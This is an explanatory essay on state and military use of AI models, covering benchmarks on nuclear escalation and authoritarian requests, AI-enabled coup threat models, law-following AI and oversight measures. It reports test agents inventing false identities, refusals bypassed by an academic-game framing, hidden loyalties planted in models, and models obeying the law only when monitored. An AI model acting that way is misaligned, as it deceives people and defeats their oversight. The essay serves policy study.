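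Faulty instructions in some runs made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security team noticed the traffic only after agents had been misbehaving for about three days.

Other testers can avoid the same mistake because the institute published what happened. If a similar accident occurred on a classified network, the developer might never learn that its model had invented false identities, and other agencies might repeat the experiment. Secrecy about the tests themselves is also a problem, according to Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, because the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks in the White House's unpublished framework.

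An agency is justified in withholding details from an incident report that may reveal a weapon's weakness or an intelligence method. But the British report was useful mainly for its findings about the agents' behaviour and the testers' errors. An agency could send such lessons to developers in confidence when it can't publish them.

### Are models reliable enough for war?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by choosing which options an adviser sees. Several teams have therefore tested models in simulated crises.

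In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

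GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference. Even so, an officer who had tested the model only without deadlines would have underestimated how often it used these weapons under one.

The games may exaggerate how readily a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real adviser, because the models were playing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models for single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes, then gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times. The models chose to threaten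 or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model, and most of these were threats.

No answer in this benchmark is officially right, so a high rate of nuclear threats does not prove that a model is bad at strategy. The inconsistency is more worrying. When only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get different advice and not know it. People also disagree with each other, and some of the inconsistency comes from a setting that makes models' answers more random. But officers who expect a machine to be consistent may rely on a single answer.

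The language of a question can affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models each control one of two fictional countries competing for a resource, and gave every model the same history up to a decision in the tenth round. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike. All nine answered once the experiment presented the choice as a move in an academic game, so a military planner running a wargame would get past such refusals without trying.

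A model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to whether it follows the laws of war when it does answer. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% for legal compliance while refusing 8.1% of requests, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% while refusing 18.4%. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31%. That low score matters because a drone that loses its connection to a data centre has to rely on a smaller model on board.

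A defender of military AI can point out that these experiments mostly used ordinary models with little preparation. In a 2024 wargame, five models each directed eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, revisited that experiment and substantially reduced the escalation with two simple changes to the set-up. It concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Militaries can also test a model on their own tasks and compare it with tired, frightened people rather than with perfection. Nguyen argues that the government should build its own test range and evaluation methods for this purpose.

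Better preparation will probably reduce errors, but it helps less if officers stop checking for them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents weaken human control because they decide when to ask a person for help. A commander might write a rule that the agent must seek approval before any strike likely to endanger civilians. The agent then interprets "likely" and "endanger", so the commander sees only the strikes it classifies as covered by the rule. Software outside the model could require approval for every strike. This is safer but slower, and approval may become a formality if an officer has only seconds for each strike.

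A different problem arises in mass decisions about people, where even an accurate model will flag mostly innocent people if it is looking for something rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning violence, and a model classifies 99% of residents correctly. It will find 99 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a hundred is dangerous. Police might find the list useful as leads to check, but if they used it to stop people from flying, almost everyone affected would be innocent.

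### Asking models to help abuse power

A model can also do exactly what an official asks when the request is oppressive. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments, such as tracking dissidents and spreading disinformation. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from undisguised requests to programming tasks in which only the surrounding code revealed the purpose.

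Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five models complied with the programming tasks almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour without questioning what the database was for. Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents, but such refusals were very rare. Other models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked the grades against human judgement.

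These results suggest that refusals protect least when programmers build such a system through many small changes, which is probably how a modern state would do it. Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which did better on it, as Hall reports on Free Systems. Training on a test makes a good score less informative, so Hall wants to write new scenarios and keep them secret.

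*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests. The requests were split equally among users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, make someone else lose power, or take power from someone else. No request specified an illegal or violent method, so the models had to respond to the goal itself.

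| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else, all cases | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| A sensitive request that shifts no power | 20.3% |

The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but on average they still helped with well over half the requests to take power from a society. Some of these requests were about harmless subjects such as fiction or markets, so helping was not always wrong. The models refused more often in government settings. Their odds of refusing were also about twice as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter if agencies let agents assign work to each other. The models ran with reasoning switched off and might behave differently with it on.

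Propaganda is a more familiar use of state power. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether 17 models would help with influence operations, using more than 2,100 real examples linked to authoritarian governments. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made their output more harmful than the original claim.

But refusals can also reduce freedom, because if a state can influence what a model refuses, it can use refusals to control its citizens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional place. They refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even for a peaceful demonstration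 in support of the government. This pattern resembles Chinese censors' priorities, although the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or something else caused it.

These experiments used public models, so they do not show what Claude Gov or another government variant would do. A variant that refuses less in general may also refuse less when an official asks for something abusive, unless its developer removes only the refusals that obstruct legitimate work. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes that developers make abuse harder by removing abilities such as profiling from government models, thoroughly enough that restoring them would not be worth the effort. That could work for a model with a narrow task, but it would be much harder for an intelligence analyst's model, because profiling a foreign general takes the same skills as profiling a domestic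 protester.

### AI-enabled coups

The most far-reaching argument about danger concerns whose cooperation a ruler needs to break the law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

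One argument that state access is dangerous starts from the fact that nobody can seize or keep a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep communications working, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems and robots could do these people's work, a ruler would no longer need their consent. Whether the machines would refuse depends on whoever trains and controls them.

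Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could go wrong:

- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A president might order that military AI obey the commander-in-chief without exception. A general who received an illegal order could resign, but the AI would carry it out.
- Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty. A company executive or a foreign spy might train a model to behave normally until a certain moment. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
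- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Their opponents would then be outmatched even if every publicly available model refused to help with a coup.

Informal state access could make AI easier or harder to abuse. A contract that permits any lawful use does not require a model to obey unlawful orders, but a demand that the model never obstruct its users could make it more likely to obey them. Undisclosed early access could give a president's allies a tool that the legislature doesn't know exists. But refusing all state access would leave a few company executives in control of the most capable systems, and they might also abuse them. Government inspectors may be the only outsiders with the authority to check whether an executive has built a hidden loyalty into a model.

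The proposed remedies try to preserve the function of the people AI would replace. Developers and governments would adopt rules against AI helping with a coup and build them into the models. Independent auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make it hard for one insider to tamper with training. Companies would share powerful abilities with several institutions and disclose what their systems can do, so that no group gets far ahead in secret. Governments would buy military AI from more than one developer and let legislatures and courts examine how they use it. The June memorandum already tells agencies to use several vendors.

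One reply is that the danger is distant, because armies still need people to maintain vehicles, guard buildings and arrest opponents, and plenty of coups have succeeded without AI. This is a good reason to doubt that machines could carry out a coup today, but it is less reassuring about the next decade, since a government would have to agree to limits before it had the power to ignore them.

Another reply, from a commenter on the online forum LessWrong responding to *AI-enabled coups*, questions whether a human coup can be separated from a takeover by AI itself. The commenter argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had its own goals, the coup would give it a chance to act on them. The commenter also noted that an AI that took over a country and then handed power to the person who gave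 the order would seem well aligned. Better alignment, in the sense of making AI do what its user wants, could therefore make a coup easier.

Critics of the remedies might object that an AI that can refuse a president could wrongly block a lawful order, and that its developer would have decided what counts as a coup. Secretary Hegseth's complaint about vendors with a veto applies more strongly here than it did to a contract. Hall raises the opposite problem, that a powerful official or the chief executive of an AI company will always find a way around a model's guardrails, and concludes that society also needs rules outside the model. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues that the memorandum's reliance on the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

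### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the person directing them wants to break it. They define agents as AI that can do "anything a human can do in front of a computer" (quoted in LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Such an agent would not have to decide what is good, and a customer could still use it for something unpleasant but legal.

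Requiring AI agents to obey the law, even when instructed to break it, matters most for governments. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for officials to verify that agents will do this before giving them any government power. An agent that helped run a tax office would then refuse to open an illegal investigation of a president's critic, as a conscientious official would.

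One difficulty is that legal duties apply to persons, and an AI is not a person. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law to saying that "cows should follow the law". Lawmakers could give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. They could also require developers to make an agent refuse to do anything that would be illegal for a human.

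It is harder to settle who decides what is illegal. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders a military AI to shut down the phone network in a city where people are protesting. Government lawyers say the order is legal, and no court has ruled. If the AI accepts the lawyers' opinion, it adds little protection beyond an any-lawful-use clause. If it acts on its own prediction of how a court would rule, its training may lead it to override an elected official during a real emergency. If it waits for a judge, people may die in the meantime. *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls "lawful" a standard that will look "increasingly shaky" as AI improves.

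Military law offers a partial answer. Many countries require soldiers to refuse orders that are obviously criminal, such as shooting prisoners, but expect them to obey when the law is unclear. An AI could follow the same rule and report doubtful orders to someone outside the chain of command. This would stop the clearest abuses, but not a ruler who can change the law or whose lawyers can make an abuse look arguably legal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when those rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, so an AI trained to obey the law might obey a dictator's decrees as readily as laws passed by a parliament.

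Researchers can test a model's respect for the law by giving it openly unlawful orders, such as a request for a war crime, and counting its refusals, but these are easy cases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead has models choose a series of actions as a conflict develops, because many situations in real wars are not clearly illegal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of law-following AI. One technical worry is that a model might obey the law during tests and break it when it is not being monitored.

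A government would also have to choose to buy an AI that could refuse its orders. The June memorandum requires systems that Nguyen describes as "steerable to the commander's intent". An agent that refused only criminal orders might qualify, because a lawful commander should not intend a crime. But the officials who decide whether it qualifies would be among those whose orders it might refuse.

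## Who should decide what a state may do with private AI?

Even if an AI refused every clearly illegal order, people would still have to decide what a state may do when the law is unclear or silent. The elected executive, the company that made the model, the legislature, and judges or inspectors all have some claim to make that decision, but few people want any one of them to make it alone. For example, Secretary Hegseth asks only for lawful uses, which leaves Congress free to change the law, and Dario Amodei accepts that the Department of War may buy AI from other companies.

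### The elected executive

Hegseth and his under secretary, Emil Michael, want the executive to choose among lawful uses because voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company. The executive also knows the mission and the intelligence behind it, can decide within minutes, and takes the blame if soldiers die because they lacked a tool. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view in September. According to Clearinghouse, Judge Katsas treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's responsibility.

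But an executive with this power also judges whether its own actions are legal. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required. Lawyers in his own Justice Department wrote that this was legal. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, a year after voters re-elected him.

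Defenders of executive control can answer that government lawyers sometimes refuse to approve what a president wants. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders would not certify part of the same programme and prepared to resign, so Bush changed it. But that check depended on a few officials being willing to lose their jobs, and no outsider could tell whether they should have objected to more.

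Internal rules have a similar weakness. Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, reports that current policy requires military leaders to check an AI's targeting suggestions independently, but it also relays a warning that such rules may be hard to enforce in fast-moving combat.

### The company that made the model

Amodei's two limits rest on different kinds of knowledge. His claim that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare is about the product, and Anthropic has seen test results and failures that no customer has. That advantage is greatest when a model is new, because customers can run tests too. In early testing, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

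The limit on mass surveillance is mainly a political judgement. An AI developer can explain how much a model could infer from purchased phone locations, but it has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Amodei's argument that the law has fallen behind the technology is a case for Congress to act. Until Congress does, he can say that Anthropic is only declining to take part in the surveillance.

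The department can turn to other suppliers, so critics exaggerate when they call this an unelected company's veto over defence policy. Their criticism would become much stronger if one developer got far ahead of the rest. The public also can't count on a company to keep its limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during negotiations, and a new owner or a bad year could lead it to drop the others.

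Many people who would not let a company run defence policy still think it should be able to refuse without punishment. The docket published by Clearinghouse shows an unusual range of groups that filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit:

- former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force) and retired senior officers
- four technology trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association
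- civil-liberties groups from the American Civil Liberties Union to the libertarian Cato Institute
- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity

Trade groups and AI company employees made arguments before Judge Lin about cancelled contracts and stifled debate. These arguments concern the penalty for refusing, so they do not show that a company's limits are wise. The OpenAI employees filed within two weeks of OpenAI's agreement with the department. The former military leaders' support for Anthropic suggests that a person can believe in civilian command and still oppose the exclusion. Supporters of the government had until 6 May to file their own briefs.

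### The legislature

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants Congress to set the limits. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, says the aim is to have clear rules that keep humans in charge, not to stifle progress. A statute would bind the next administration and apply to every supplier, so no company would have to bargain for limits alone or lose business to a less careful competitor.

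Senators introduced several bills in 2026:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, from certain domestic surveillance and from killing without appropriate human judgement |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audits of high-consequence uses, and notice of them to Congress |
| HALO Act | Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
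| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons |

Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers and require detailed records of how the military selected its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. In the House, Don Beyer and Tom Barrett proposed to put human oversight of AI weapons into law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

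Most of these ideas can become law only as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed text into its version in June. Commanders would have to be able to supervise an AI weapon, intervene and stop it. The committee adopted Slotkin's three bans but dropped the waiver she had offered for autonomous weapons, so its text is stricter than her bill. It also ordered a repository of failures and near misses. The House version would have the department update its autonomous weapons directive to cover AI that recommends the use of force, and set up a programme for reporting AI incidents.

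The Arms Control Association finds the Senate text less specific about surveillance than the Democrats' separate bills, so it may not settle whether an agency can analyse purchased records about Americans. Accounts of the two versions mention no provision that would stop the department from punishing a supplier for refusing a contract term. Congress could fix that by writing Judge Henderson's narrower reading of the 2018 supply-chain law into the statute.

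Neither version addresses the speed of AI-assisted targeting. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes. Just Security points out that the bills call for human judgement without specifying how much time or information an officer needs to exercise it.

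#### Where the bills stand

The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to take up the committee's version, S. 4784, had failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

AI had little to do with the delay. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) explains that Democrats were protesting the war. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House then tied its version to a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

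In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include limits on AI. There is no public report that the authorization bill had become law by early December. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. A separate bill funds the department, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its version in mid-November.

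Congress is slow, and Anthropic released several generations of models while lawmakers debated one bill. This is the obvious argument against relying on Congress, but a good rule need not name a model, and the defence bill lets Congress revise the rules every year. Since the 1977 fiscal year, defence authorisation acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, in mid-November. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both versions of the bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, so lawmakers evidently want a larger role.

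Passing a law may also achieve less than its sponsors hope. Congress has required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI but gave it no staff or budget of its own, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Waivers can also weaken a law. The Coons–Reed bill would exempt weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress is told and does not object. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says Congress should have to vote for each exception instead. In the same article, the defence scholar Michael Klare calls the exceptions in two of the bills strict but concedes that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

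The public agrees with the legislators, at least in general terms. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which found that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. The group campaigns for such rules, and the alternative in its question was to leave the decision entirely to AI, which few people would choose.

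### Judges and inspectors

Supporters of independent approval want someone with no stake in the operation or the sale to check what the government does. James Renwick recommended this for Australia's compulsory notices, and the European Court of Human Rights faulted Britain for letting a minister authorise mass interception. In the Anthropic case, 149 former judges filed a brief with the Democracy Defenders Fund supporting the company.

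But judges often defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. They also act only after someone sues, and people whom an AI model has secretly profiled don't know they have a reason to sue.

How far a judge defers to the government depends on what the judge has to decide. A court is badly placed to say which model a commander needs, but it can determine whether an agency followed its own procedures, as Lin did. A secret court with regular access to an agency's files can go further than one that hears a single lawsuit. An inspector can act without a lawsuit and can have technical staff, but can usually only report a problem, not order the agency to fix it.

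### Britain's proposal for international principles

National limits do not bind other countries, and governments often resist rules that their rivals do not follow. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a separate British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

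Independent checks and disclosure of incidents would address weaknesses in informal access if the compact applied them to governments as well as companies. Human control is a less certain protection. It guards against an AI that acts on its own, but not against a ruler who uses an obedient AI to seize power, because that ruler is also a human in control. G20 agreements are normally not legally binding, and the United States, China and Russia would all have to accept the wording, so a general commitment is easier to get than a right to inspect a military's systems.

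### Five practical measures

Someone has to check whether the government keeps to the limits, whoever sets them. Surveillance and arms procurement offer some evidence on which methods of checking work.

| Measure | Failure it would prevent | Who could block it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published contract terms | A company promises the public more than its contract says | The department, by classifying the terms, or the company, by claiming commercial secrecy | Publication exposed surveillance abuses, but often late |
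| Logs that an independent inspector can read | Misuse that no outsider can see | The secretary or the president | Good when the inspector got the records |
| Cleared outside auditors | Faults that an agency's own testers miss or play down | The agency, by refusing clearances, or the company, by refusing access | Useful, but easy to weaken |
| Notice to legislators | A programme unknown outside the executive | The president, by telling few members or telling them late | Poor at stopping anything |
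| Limits in statute | An executive that rewrites its own rules | A Senate minority or a president's veto | Lasting, but a president has evaded them |

Publishing contract terms is the easiest measure. Doing so may already have helped, since OpenAI announced its wording on purchased data two days after publishing excerpts from its agreement. Publication has a longer record in surveillance law, where the government has had to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release since 2015. An opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched intercepted communications for information about protesters, among others. Congress tightened the rules the following year. The department could publish limits on use without revealing operations, though an adversary would learn something from a very detailed list.

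Published terms do not show whether anyone obeys them, so an inspector also needs logs. The best precedent is the FBI's informal access to phone company records. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had obtained records with more than 700 letters that claimed an emergency and usually promised a subpoena later. In many cases there was no emergency. The inspector general found this during an audit that Congress had ordered, and the FBI stopped using the letters. For AI, the Senate bill would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. An inspector would still need the right to read those records, and the secretary of defence can currently stop some inquiries on national security grounds.

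Outside auditors could bring technical skills that few inspectors have. They might test a government variant of a model for hidden loyalties or measure how often it helps with abusive requests. Congress created an independent office inside the Pentagon in 1983 to test weapons because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own. The office has reported faults in expensive programmes that the services wanted to keep. The Senate bill would have the office test military AI, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

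The United States has had a similar body for surveillance, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members can see classified information but do not work for the agencies. In 2014 the board found that the NSA's mass collection of phone records had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme a year later. President Trump removed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it unable to take formal action.

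Presidents accept notice to legislators more easily than any other measure, perhaps because it rarely stops them. The Bush administration told a few members of Congress about its warrantless interception. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. Presidents must also notify Congress before large foreign arms sales. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution against it, although individual members have delayed sales and won changes. Notice about AI would work better if it reached technical staff with security clearances and if a use had to stop unless Congress approved it. Gillibrand's bill would instead let the department delay some notices when immediate disclosure might endanger national security.

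Statutory limits are the hardest to obtain and the only measure here that an administration cannot lawfully cancel by itself. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required court orders where SHAMROCK had needed only a company's cooperation, and the act's basic system has lasted almost fifty years. Bush's programme showed that a president can still break such a law in secret by relying on a favourable legal opinion. But the act gave his own lawyers a reason to object, and it gave Congress and the courts a standard for judging the programme once newspapers had exposed it.
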